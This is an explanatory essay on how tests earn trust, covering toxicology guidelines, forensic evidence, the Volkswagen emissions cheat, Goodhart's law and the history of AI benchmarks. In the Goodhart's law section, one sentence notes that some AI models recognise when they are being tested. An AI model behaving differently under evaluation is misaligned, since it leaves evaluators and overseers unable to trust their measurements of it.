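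A test's purpose can be narrow. One OECD guideline uses laboratory-grown tissue that resembles the cornea, but only to identify chemicals that need no warning label for eye damage. The company can leave off the label if the tissue survives, but if it doesn't, the test alone doesn't show how severe the damage would be.

### One method's route to a guideline

The local lymph node assay is a test of whether a chemical can cause skin allergies. Researchers put the chemical on the ears of mice and then measure how much the immune cells in nearby lymph nodes have multiplied. The original version used a radioactive label. American and European validation bodies endorsed it in 1999, and the OECD adopted it as a guideline in 2002. Daicel, a Japanese chemical company, then developed a version without radioactivity.

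A Japanese scientific society organised the validation study for Daicel's version. Such studies usually involve at least three laboratories, whose staff know the chemicals only by code numbers, so they can't adjust a result to fit what they expect. The organisers check how often the laboratories agree and calculate the test's sensitivity (the share of harmful chemicals it detects) and specificity (the share of harmless chemicals it clears).

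The American validation committee, ICCVAM, arranged an independent review of the results. The OECD's national coordinators, who decide by consensus, then adopted the method in 2010 as Test Guideline 442A. The method removed the need for radioactivity but still uses mice.

Adoption has legal force because of an OECD agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a company follows a test guideline and the OECD's rules of good laboratory practice, every other member country must accept the data. A government can still decide which data it requires and what conclusions to draw, but it can't make the company repeat the test. Regulators introduced good laboratory practice in the 1970s after companies submitted fraudulent results.

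Some candidate tests fail. Laboratories in several countries tried the Bhas 42 assay, which looks for cancer-like changes in cultured cells, but the results were too weak to support a guideline. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early cell test for chemicals that mimic oestrogen. The test gave encouraging results in the lead laboratory but failed in others. The developers then built a more stable cell line, and that version became a guideline. In another oestrogen test, which used breast cancer cells, results for chemicals that block the hormone were reproducible between laboratories in only 14 of 26 cases, and work on the test stopped after 2012.

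By November 2024, 31 of the OECD's 76 guidelines on human health used no live animals, according to Kojima. Most of these 31 cover effects on the skin and eyes, genetic damage or interference with hormones. Very few cover harm to the body as a whole from repeated exposure.

### The dispute over speed

Reformers think this is far too slow. In *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues (2023) point out that safety data are missing or incomplete for many of the thousands of chemicals on the European market. Filling the gaps with the tests the law currently requires would probably take a decade or more. Some people have proposed making interlaboratory studies optional so that new methods could reach regulators sooner.

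Jacobs and colleagues reject that proposal outright. They cite a survey in which more than 70% of about 1,500 scientists had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, with chemistry and biology doing worst. Several of the authors work for chemical and consumer goods companies, which gain a lot from data that every member country must accept. That gives them a commercial reason to defend the present system, but it also means that cautious regulators aren't the only people arguing for strict validation.

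Their examples suggest that interlaboratory studies cause little of the delay. The study for KeratinoSens, a test for allergens that uses human skin cells, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD adopted the method only in 2015. Laboratories finished the experiments for a test on fish gill cells in under two years, and adoption followed five years later, in 2021. For the kDPRA, another allergy test, the whole process took only three years. The defenders chose these examples, but other dates fit the pattern. In 1997 a European committee endorsed a cell test for chemicals that become harmful in sunlight, and the OECD published its guideline in 2004. Jacobs and colleagues add that many studies are slow because the developer sends out a method that isn't ready.

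The law also causes delays. For complex kinds of harm, European rules specify particular animal studies, and the criteria for classifying a chemical refer to results from people or from animal tests. Schmeisser and colleagues conclude that a company can hardly satisfy these rules with a set of cell tests, however good they are. In the United States, Birnbaum, who directed the institute that ran ICCVAM, admitted in *15 Years Out* (2013) that regulators had been slow to use the methods the committee recommended. Some methods were valid but didn't meet a particular agency's needs. Birnbaum responded by letting the regulatory agencies set the committee's agenda.

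I think the defenders are right about interlaboratory studies, because dropping them would save perhaps a year or two but remove the step that exposed the unstable oestrogen test. The reformers have a stronger case on relevance, which is usually judged by comparison with animal results. The OECD added a revision of Guidance Document 34 to its work plan in April 2023, largely because of concern about delays, and a year later Jacobs and colleagues reported that work had begun.

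### Patients and animals as the point of comparison

CLSI's *Harmonization of Glycohemoglobin Measurements* (2002), an American consensus guideline, describes the HbA1c programme as tying laboratories to a "common, outcomes-based reference system", where the outcomes were what happened to patients. Toxicologists use human data where they have any, but they mostly judge a new method by whether its results match those of an older animal test. Schmeisser and colleagues accept that animal testing has protected people well overall, but they cite research that questions how reproducible the tests are and how well results in rodents carry over to other species, including humans.

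As in psychology, judging a new test against an imperfect one can make a good test look bad. Suppose an animal test correctly predicts whether a chemical harms people 80% of the time, a new cell test does so 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The two tests agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which is 74% of the time. A regulator who treats the animal test as the truth will conclude that the cell test is only 74% accurate. A cell test that made exactly the same mistakes as the animal test would score 100%, although it would be right about people only 80% of the time.

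Toxicologists can partly get around this by combining methods that each measure a known step in how the harm occurs. In a skin allergy, the chemical first binds to proteins, then activates skin cells, and then activates immune cells that alert the rest of the immune system. The OECD has separate guidelines for tests of each step. None of these tests is enough on its own, but in 2021 the OECD adopted fixed rules for combining their results. Regulators can use these rules to classify a chemical as a strong allergen, a weak one or neither. The case for such a combination rests on the biology as well as on agreement with the results of mouse tests.

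The HbA1c programme also started from a flawed reference, since the trial's assay read about 2 percentage points too high. But the error was similar across samples, so chemists could correct it with a single equation. Toxicologists can't correct animal tests this way, because a test may be right about one chemical and wrong about the next.

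## Forensic and emissions tests, 1980s to 2010s: when courts and regulators trusted tests too soon

Before the OECD adopts a cell test, several laboratories usually have to run it on coded chemicals to measure how often it gives the wrong result. For most of the twentieth century, American courts required no such testing of the experts who compared fingerprints, hairs and bite marks. Nobody knew how often those experts were wrong, and some testified that they never made mistakes. Exhaust tests later misled car regulators even though the instruments were accurate, because Volkswagen had programmed its cars to run more cleanly during the test than on the road.

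### DNA typing on trial

DNA typing reached American courtrooms in the late 1980s. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2017), defence lawyers rarely challenged it because the technique was impressive, prosecutors quoted enormous odds, and a challenge could cost more than the client had.

The case that changed this began in New York in February 1987, when Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the watch of a suspect named Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a private testing company, concluded that it was Ponce's. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidental match at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

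Lifecodes used an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs. At some sites, the length of the fragments varies a lot from person to person. An electric field pulls the fragments through a gel, where shorter ones travel further. A radioactive probe then makes the fragments from one site show up as dark bands on X-ray film. If the bands from two samples line up, the analyst looks up how common each band is and multiplies the frequencies.

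The hearing on this evidence in *People v. Castro* took twelve weeks. In 1989 the judge, Gerald Sheindlin, accepted the theory behind the tests, which no witness disputed, and agreed that laboratories could do such tests reliably. He then considered whether Lifecodes had actually done so. At one site the film showed three bands for Ponce and five for the blood on the watch. If the two extra bands were human, the blood was not Ponce's. Lifecodes attributed them to bacteria, although its own probes for bacterial DNA had not detected them, and it never repeated the test. It had also used a contaminated probe, and had tested the sex of the blood's donor without both male and female control samples. Two scientists who had testified for the prosecution returned to testify for the defence and called the tests at the disputed site inconclusive.

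The odds were wrong too, because Lifecodes used one rule to declare a match and another to calculate how rare the bands were. Suppose a laboratory accepts any band within a window that covers 10% of people, but calculates rarity from a narrower window that covers only 2%. With four independent bands, the chance of a coincidental match is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but the laboratory would report 0.02⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million.

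Sheindlin barred the evidence that the blood was Ponce's because the films were too poor to establish a match. He allowed the same films as evidence that it wasn't Castro's, because those bands were plainly in different places and could be interpreted without statistics. Castro later pleaded guilty and said that the blood was Ponce's. Lifecodes had apparently reached the right answer, but the court couldn't have known that from the laboratory's work.

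Two committees of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then tried to settle how laboratories should work. The first, in 1992, called for accreditation, regular proficiency tests and written rules for declaring a match. It also worried that multiplying frequencies might exaggerate how rare a profile is, because some bands could be more common within particular ethnic groups. It therefore proposed that laboratories use the highest frequency found in any of several populations, and never go below a fixed minimum. Many geneticists thought this arbitrary. By 1996 much better data on different populations were available, and the second committee replaced the proposal with ordinary multiplication and a small correction for shared ancestry.

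The committees also disagreed about how to deal with laboratory mistakes. The first wanted juries to hear each laboratory's error rate. The second thought that an average from past proficiency tests revealed little about any one case. It advised laboratories to save part of each sample so that another laboratory could repeat the test. Examiners of a bite mark on skin usually can't offer a second sample, so their average error rate matters more.

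### The Daubert factors

New York judged scientific evidence by whether specialists generally accepted the method, a test from the 1923 case *Frye*. This works badly when the only specialists are people who make a living from the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader test and made them gatekeepers, as Judicature's *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* puts it. A judge weighs the method's error rate and whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, whether standards govern its use and whether the relevant scientists accept it. A method can fail on one factor and still be admitted. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to technical and other specialised experts. Some states, including New York, still use *Frye*.

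Under *Daubert*, judges might have been expected to ask fingerprint examiners for their error rate, but the available answers were not based on tests. The Justice Department had described fingerprinting as infallible in 1984, and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that examiners made one error in 11 million cases. Both claims appear in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

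### Hairs, bite marks and a wrong fingerprint

Once DNA typing was reliable, it revealed errors in older forensic methods. By 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, and in many of their cases an expert had told the jury that hairs, bullets or bite marks pointed to the defendant. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that the Bureau's examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope. In 9 of 80 cases, or 11%, the hairs came from different people. That figure is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which depends partly on how many of the suspects were guilty, so it doesn't measure how often an examiner would match hairs from two different people. A later review found that FBI examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the trials where they used hair against a defendant.

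Bite-mark experts had a statistical argument that resembled the one for DNA. In a 1984 paper, researchers took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax, assumed without evidence that the measurements were unrelated, and multiplied their probabilities. They put the chance of two people matching at less than one in six trillion. In 2010 other researchers checked the assumption by comparing 344 dental casts with each other. They found 32 pairs that matched on five teeth, although the multiplied odds implied less than a one in a million chance of finding even one.

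Skin also stretches and distorts, so a bite in a living person is much harder to read than one in wax. In one study, a machine fitted with casts of known teeth bit live pigs. When the true biter's teeth were not among the choices, certified examiners still named someone in 17% of cases. In another study, the specialists' own board showed its certified members 100 photographs of injuries. All 38 who finished agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to tell if the injury was a human bite.

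Fingerprints kept their reputation for longer. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, which turned out to be wrong. After studying Mayfield's clear prints, the FBI's examiners had started to see features of them in the blurred print from the scene. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case five years before, but said the pair came from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people are too few to measure the size of this effect, but the result showed that an examiner's answer could depend on information other than the prints.

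In 2009 another National Research Council committee reviewed the whole field of forensic science for Congress. It concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence without meaningful validation or any measured error rate.

### Measuring examiners' errors

PCAST turned this criticism into a requirement it called foundational validity. Studies must show that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Long experience and professional agreement can't substitute for these studies. PCAST separately considered whether the examiner in a particular case could apply the method well and had done so.

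Scientists can check each step of the procedure for analyzing ordinary DNA samples. A fingerprint examiner, however, decides by eye whether two prints are similar enough, so researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box. They give the examiner pairs of prints whose sources they know and count the wrong answers. If the correct source is always among the choices, an examiner can find it by elimination and will look more accurate than in real cases. PCAST concluded that flaws like this had led early firearms studies to understate false matches by a factor of at least 100.

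The FBI and a research company, Noblis, ran the first large study of this kind for fingerprints. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports how 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the pairs from different people difficult, the researchers searched the FBI's database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. The examiners made six false identifications. They also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once.

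The false-identification rate depends on which comparisons are counted. Ulery and colleagues divided six false identifications by 4,083 comparisons, including 455 that the examiner called "inconclusive". PCAST excluded those 455 because a jury normally hears from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It also recommended giving juries the upper 95% confidence bound, which was 1 in 306, to avoid understating the risk. At that rate, examiners would average about 12 errors in 3,628 comparisons and have only a 5% chance of making six or fewer. The police in Miami-Dade, Florida, ran the other study that PCAST considered properly designed.

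| Fingerprint study | False identifications among conclusive answers | Best estimate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The council objected to removing the 35 apparent clerical errors afterwards, because the researchers couldn't be certain they were clerical. Even without them, the rate is thousands of times higher than one in 11 million.

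These bounds assume that every comparison is an independent trial, which is doubtful. *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the exercise with 156 examiners and a larger database. Examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of their responses to non-matching pairs, but one examiner made most of these errors. A different group of volunteers might have had a much lower or higher rate, and the simple bound doesn't allow for that.

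Even when an error rate is well measured, the chance that a particular identification is wrong also depends on how many of the comparisons are true matches. If half are, then with the FBI study's rates about 1 identification in 560 will be false. If only 1 in 100 is a true match, as might happen when a computer proposes many lookalikes, 10,000 comparisons will produce about 92 correct identifications and 16 false ones, so 15% of the identifications will be wrong.

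A second examiner can catch many mistakes. In the FBI study, no two examiners made the same false identification. The Justice Department suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong, but PCAST replied that both may err on the same difficult prints. The study's data on missed matches support PCAST. Examiners missed 7.5% of matches, so multiplying the rates predicts that two examiners would both miss a match 0.56% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85% from the examiners' actual answers.

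### What prosecutors objected to, and what courts did

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, attacked the council's report within two months, complaining that the working group had no forensic scientists and that its chair, Eric Lander, was on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Lander had also testified for the defence in *Castro*. The prosecutors' main legal argument was that comparing fingerprints or bullets is technical or specialised knowledge, for which *Daubert* doesn't require scientific validity. The council answered that it was unclear how else anyone could test such a method, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in a manual for judges. The council's argument is stronger, because a jury needs to know how often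 examiners are wrong, whether or not comparing bullets is a science.

The association had a stronger case when it accused the council of relaxing its own rules. The council wanted several published studies by people with no stake in the result, but it accepted fingerprints based on two. The FBI had run one itself, and the other had not appeared in a journal. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) makes a similar criticism from the opposite side. Examiners follow no single specified method, so the studies measure the accuracy of a mixture of personal approaches, and nobody can say which of them works. The 1972 crash-test ruling rested on much the same defect, an instrument that different people could build differently.

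The association's defence of bite marks was much weaker. It argued that bite marks are valuable in child abuse cases, where only a few people had access to the child and an examiner can often rule out all but one. But examiners would have to recognise a bite and rule out people who didn't make it, and the experiments suggest they can't do either reliably.

Courts have mostly kept admitting the evidence while restricting what experts may say about it. The National Institute of Justice's *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*, a database of rulings, shows that judges have largely refused to exclude fingerprints. Many judges don't let firearms examiners claim absolute certainty. Bite-mark evidence has fared worse. In 2020 a Georgia court ordered a new trial after three forensic dentists, including the prosecution's former expert, said that current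 guidelines would no longer treat the mark as evidence of guilt. That year, however, a New Jersey appeals court wrote that no American court had ever excluded bite-mark testimony.

The pressure produced research. In 2016 the council knew of only one suitable firearms study, which had found a false match in 1 of 66 conclusive comparisons. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers and estimated false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. Judges now cite such studies when they admit firearms evidence. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules on experts made explicit that the side offering the evidence must show it is more likely than not to be reliable. According to the accompanying note, judges should obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

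How to count "inconclusive" answers is still disputed. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that a handwriting study had included them in its denominator, which lowered the false-positive rate from 3.6% to 3.1%. The choice matters more if examiners answer "inconclusive" more freely in studies than in casework, which they might do because they know they are being tested. Ulery and colleagues said that participants in an ideal study would not know they were being tested, but thought this impractical across many laboratories. PCAST suggested slipping test prints into ordinary casework.

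### Volkswagen and the laboratory cycle

Regulators measure a car's exhaust emissions by running the car on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a published schedule that fixes the speed for every second, while instruments analyse the gas from the tailpipe. The temperature and fuel are also fixed, so different laboratories should get similar results from the same car. A manufacturer can check a design against the legal limit before submitting it. The test therefore met the standard of objectivity that the court applied to crash dummies.

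The same regularity made the test easy to recognise. A car on rollers covers a known distance in a known time, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the engine ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, below the limit. Otherwise it ran in a mode where the emission controls did much less. Depending on the model, full control used more fuel, wore out a filter faster or emptied a tank of cleaning fluid sooner, all of which a driver would notice.

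Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure how diesel cars performed on American roads. They put portable analysers in the back of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 to sample the exhaust during driving. They drove five routes in California, through cities, on motorways and in the hills, and took the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

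Their May 2014 report compared the results with the American limit of 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Depending on the route, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly route, so neither the portable equipment nor ordinary driving could easily explain the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory of California's air regulator.

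Three cars couldn't show how widespread the problem was, and the measurements didn't reveal its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that emissions were still too high and kept questioning the company. In September 2015, after federal and state officials refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

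Researchers had filled the gap in forensics by giving fingerprint examiners more problems with known answers. More runs of the emissions test would not have helped in the same way, because they would only have produced the same low reading with greater precision. The reading was correct for a car on rollers, but regulators wrongly assumed that it also described the car on a road.

### Goodhart's law

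In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure tends to stop being a good one when someone uses it as a target.

The law applies when somebody gains from a good result and can get it more easily than by improving what the test is meant to measure. Steel mills gain when their bars survive a pendulum test. Carmakers gain from good crash ratings, but it is hard to protect a dummy in a crash without also protecting a person in a similar one. They could still save money by strengthening only the side of the car that the test covered. With emissions, adding a few lines of software cost less than building a car that stayed clean on the road. The law can apply without fraud or even a plan, since some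 AI models recognise tests although nobody programmed them to.

One remedy is to make the test less predictable. The European Commission began work on road tests in 2011, after its scientists found that diesel cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017, new models in the European Union also had to pass a 90- to 120-minute drive on public roads, divided between town, country and motorway, with portable equipment on board to measure emissions. Traffic, weather and the driver make each trip different, so there is no fixed schedule for a car's software to detect.

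They also make the result less repeatable, and portable instruments are less precise than those in a laboratory. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly for this reason and partly to give manufacturers time to redesign their engines. Regulators have since reduced the allowance in steps. A trip is valid only within set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still design a car that is clean only within those limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency kept its laboratory cycle, but a week after it made the Volkswagen case public, it told manufacturers that it would add checks without telling them in advance what these were.

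## AI benchmarks, 1980s to 2024: from research contests to safety decisions

In the 1980s, speech recognition researchers began holding back test material, mainly to convince sceptical funders that their results were real. Their method became the usual way to measure progress in AI. By the end of 2023, companies were using tests based on it to decide whether a model was safe to release.

### Speech recognition and the shared task

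In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter that likened the appeal of speech recognition to that of extracting gold from the sea. Pierce wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment". *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of a pioneer of the field, describes the letter's effect as devastating. Most American companies and academics left speech recognition or turned to very limited problems.

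Overclaiming continued elsewhere in language research. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that each grant proposal promised more than the last, and that at the end of each round researchers declared the old problems solved. When Church wanted to work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues told him that this problem was already solved, along with the rest of syntax.

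Charles Wayne started a speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Every team would build its system with the same training recordings, run it on the same test recordings, and report the same measure. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM already compared its own algorithms this way. Wayne applied the method to competing laboratories, and it became known as the shared task or common task.

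The DARPA speech recognition tests took a few rounds to work properly. In the first test, in March 1987, the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) each processed 100 recorded sentences. They used different speakers because only BBN's system had to learn each speaker's voice beforehand. Pallett explains in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that they also used their own scoring software. CMU's system sometimes wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's treated San Diego as two words where the official transcript had one. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, therefore wrote a common scoring program for the October round. In June 1988 the Bureau gave both kinds of system the same 300 sentences, according to Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*.

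The program lined up the system's output with the correct transcript and counted the words that the system had substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*). For a transcript of *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "show all ships in port" and a speech recognition system writes "show tall ships port", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. The scoring program counts errors by aligning the system's output with the words spoken, and this alignment can go wrong when most of the output is wrong. In a simulation of a very poor system that deleted 26.9% of the words, the program reported 0.16%. For a good system, the program's figure was within 0.1 percentage points of the true one.

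The organisers also saw early that a test becomes less useful with reuse. They banned teams from tuning their systems on the test sentences, but let them reuse the sentences to compare algorithms and grammars. Pallett acknowledged that so much reuse amounted to training on the test. The Bureau kept other recordings back for later rounds.

Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could now enter the field with a ready-made problem and data, and DARPA could see steady progress even when there was no product to sell. For example, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate in the broadcast news test fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. Liberman credits the method with letting many small improvements accumulate until speech recognition worked, without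 any major breakthrough. This answered Pierce's complaint about experiments, although he had expected the science to come first.

By the winter of 1992–93, NIST was running four significance tests on each pair of systems. On spoken questions about air travel, BBN had the lowest error rate, 4.3%, but three of the four tests found no significant difference between BBN and CMU. Participants also filed 146 challenges to the scoring of that year's air travel tests, and the judges upheld about two-thirds. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues admitted in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* that the speech scores didn't meet NIST's own policy of stating the uncertainty of every measurement, because the software produced one number for the whole test set. Many later leaderboards also omitted the uncertainty, and their organizers didn't acknowledge the omission.

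The scores also depended heavily on conditions that the teams knew in advance. The lowest error rate on one set of newspaper sentences was 5.3% with a headset microphone but 17.7% with other microphones, and some teams had consistently declined to report results for the other microphones. DARPA responded with a trial "stress test", in which teams had to freeze their systems before learning what kind of speech they would face. Even so, sponsors kept noticing that systems did worse on the sponsors' own tasks than in the contests. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's gap, after the researcher who pointed it out to them.

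### Text retrieval

In 1992 NIST brought the method to text search with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Until then the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC used about 750,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010).

Each system received a set of queries and ranked the documents. Two common measures were precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that are retrieved). Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every query, so the assessors judged only those that a competing system had returned. This made the judging manageable, but scorers usually treat an unjudged document as irrelevant, so a later system may get no credit for finding relevant documents that earlier ones missed.

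One research group reran its successive systems on the 1992 collection and found that results had improved by an average of 20 to 25% a year up to 1997. The collection worked much like a reference material because it stayed the same while the systems changed. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put American public support for retrieval research at about $29 million over two decades. NIST's anniversary speech, *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, cited benefits to researchers of $3 to $5 for every dollar that NIST and its partners had invested. That estimate relies on a survey of how much researchers valued TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought TREC had revitalised the field but had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections became far smaller than the web.

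### ImageNet, GLUE, MMLU and HELM

"Benchmark" originally meant a test that helped buyers compare computer hardware, as *More than Marketing* (2024) explains. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe a modern AI benchmark as combining a prediction problem, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. They say a score is a good estimate of how a system will do on new examples if the test examples are numerous, independent of the system, and drawn independently at random from the same source as the new ones. These conditions justify a conclusion about more examples of the same kind, but a claim that the system can recognise objects or understand language needs further evidence.

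ImageNet was a collection of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used roughly a million of them in 1,000 classes, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Each system could make five guesses per photograph. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate from about 26% to 16%, which persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. Training the Toronto network took five to six days on two graphics cards meant for video games, so a university group could compete.

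ImageNet's organisers kept the test labels on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In 2015 they found that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used extra accounts to submit about 200 times. Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google. With 100,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points from chance alone. If 200 equally good versions of a system had unrelated chance errors, the best would look about 0.2 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead.

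Years of ordinary competition could have done the same damage more slowly. To check, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the systems had not simply adapted to the old ones. ImageNet was therefore a good guide to which system was better, but not to how accurate a system would be on slightly different photographs.

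GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Systems passed its human comparison score in about a year, and that of the harder SuperGLUE in less than two. MMLU, released in 2020, contains about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Human comparison | First system above it |
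|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (2010) | 72% | 95% | 2015 |
| GLUE (2018) | 70 | 87 | 2019 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 72 | 90 | 2021 |
| MMLU (2020) | 44% | 90% | 2023 |

The human scores are rough. ImageNet's came mostly from one researcher who had practised on the categories, GLUE's from briefly trained online workers, and MMLU's was an estimate based partly on the results of top exam candidates. Passing them didn't show that a system matched people at seeing or reading, but it did mean that the benchmark had little room left to separate the best systems, which researchers call saturation. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, is an extreme case, with current methods at about 99.87% accuracy according to Freiesleben and Zezulka.

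MMLU also made its test answers public, whereas GLUE's organisers had kept theirs private. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which could include those answers, so it became hard to check the first of the three conditions, that the test examples are independent of the system.

Companies also chose which benchmarks to report. Researchers at Stanford University found that, on average, language models had been tested on only 18% of the main tasks the researchers considered important. In 2022 their project, HELM, tested 30 models on nearly all of those tasks under the same conditions, and measured bias, toxicity and other properties as well as accuracy. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* points out that HELM required $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though two companies waived their fees, and 20,000 hours on high-end AI chips for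 the other models. GLUE, by comparison, fitted on a laptop and ran in a few hours at most. About a year later Stanford introduced HELM Lite, a shorter version of HELM for newer models.

### Face recognition at NIST

Before 2023, NIST's testing of face recognition came closer to maturity than any other AI measurement. American agencies began comparing face recognition programs in 1993. NIST later began running the tests, and has accepted new software continuously since 2017. Developers submit compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own computers using millions of photographs from sources such as visa applications and police files. Developers never see these photographs, so they can't train their programs on them, and they have no say in which results NIST publishes.

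A face recognition program compares two photographs and gives a similarity score, and the user sets a cut-off above which the pair counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score above the cut-off, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it. Raising the cut-off lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate, so neither means much alone. NIST therefore compares programs' false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the best programs missed 79% of true matches in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. Some of this gain came from sharper photographs.

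A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for unlocking a door. But if the police search a million photographs for a suspect who isn't among them, that rate would produce about 1,000 false matches, so searches need a far stricter cut-off. In 2018 NIST tested searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

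Because NIST had so many photographs, it could also measure errors for separate groups. In 2019 it reported that many of the 189 programs it tested falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. American border officials cited the results to defend their choice of software, while campaigners cited them to support bans.

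A 2022 Virginia law allows police to use face recognition only if the program has achieved at least 98% true positives in a NIST test on relevant photographs, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law relies on NIST's test much as contracts came to rely on ASTM's method for impact testing. But although the measurement is well defined, the legal threshold is incomplete. It doesn't specify the false match rate at which the program must reach 98%, so a program that matched everybody with everybody would score 100%.

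Several circumstances made this testing possible. The question has a right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Government agencies already held huge numbers of identified photographs and had privacy reasons to keep them secret. These agencies also wanted to buy the software and helped pay for the tests, while vendors took part because a high ranking helped sales. NIST neither sold software nor decided who could use it. Most of the questions people have about language models, such as whether a model is honest or could help someone build a weapon, don't have a right answer of this kind.

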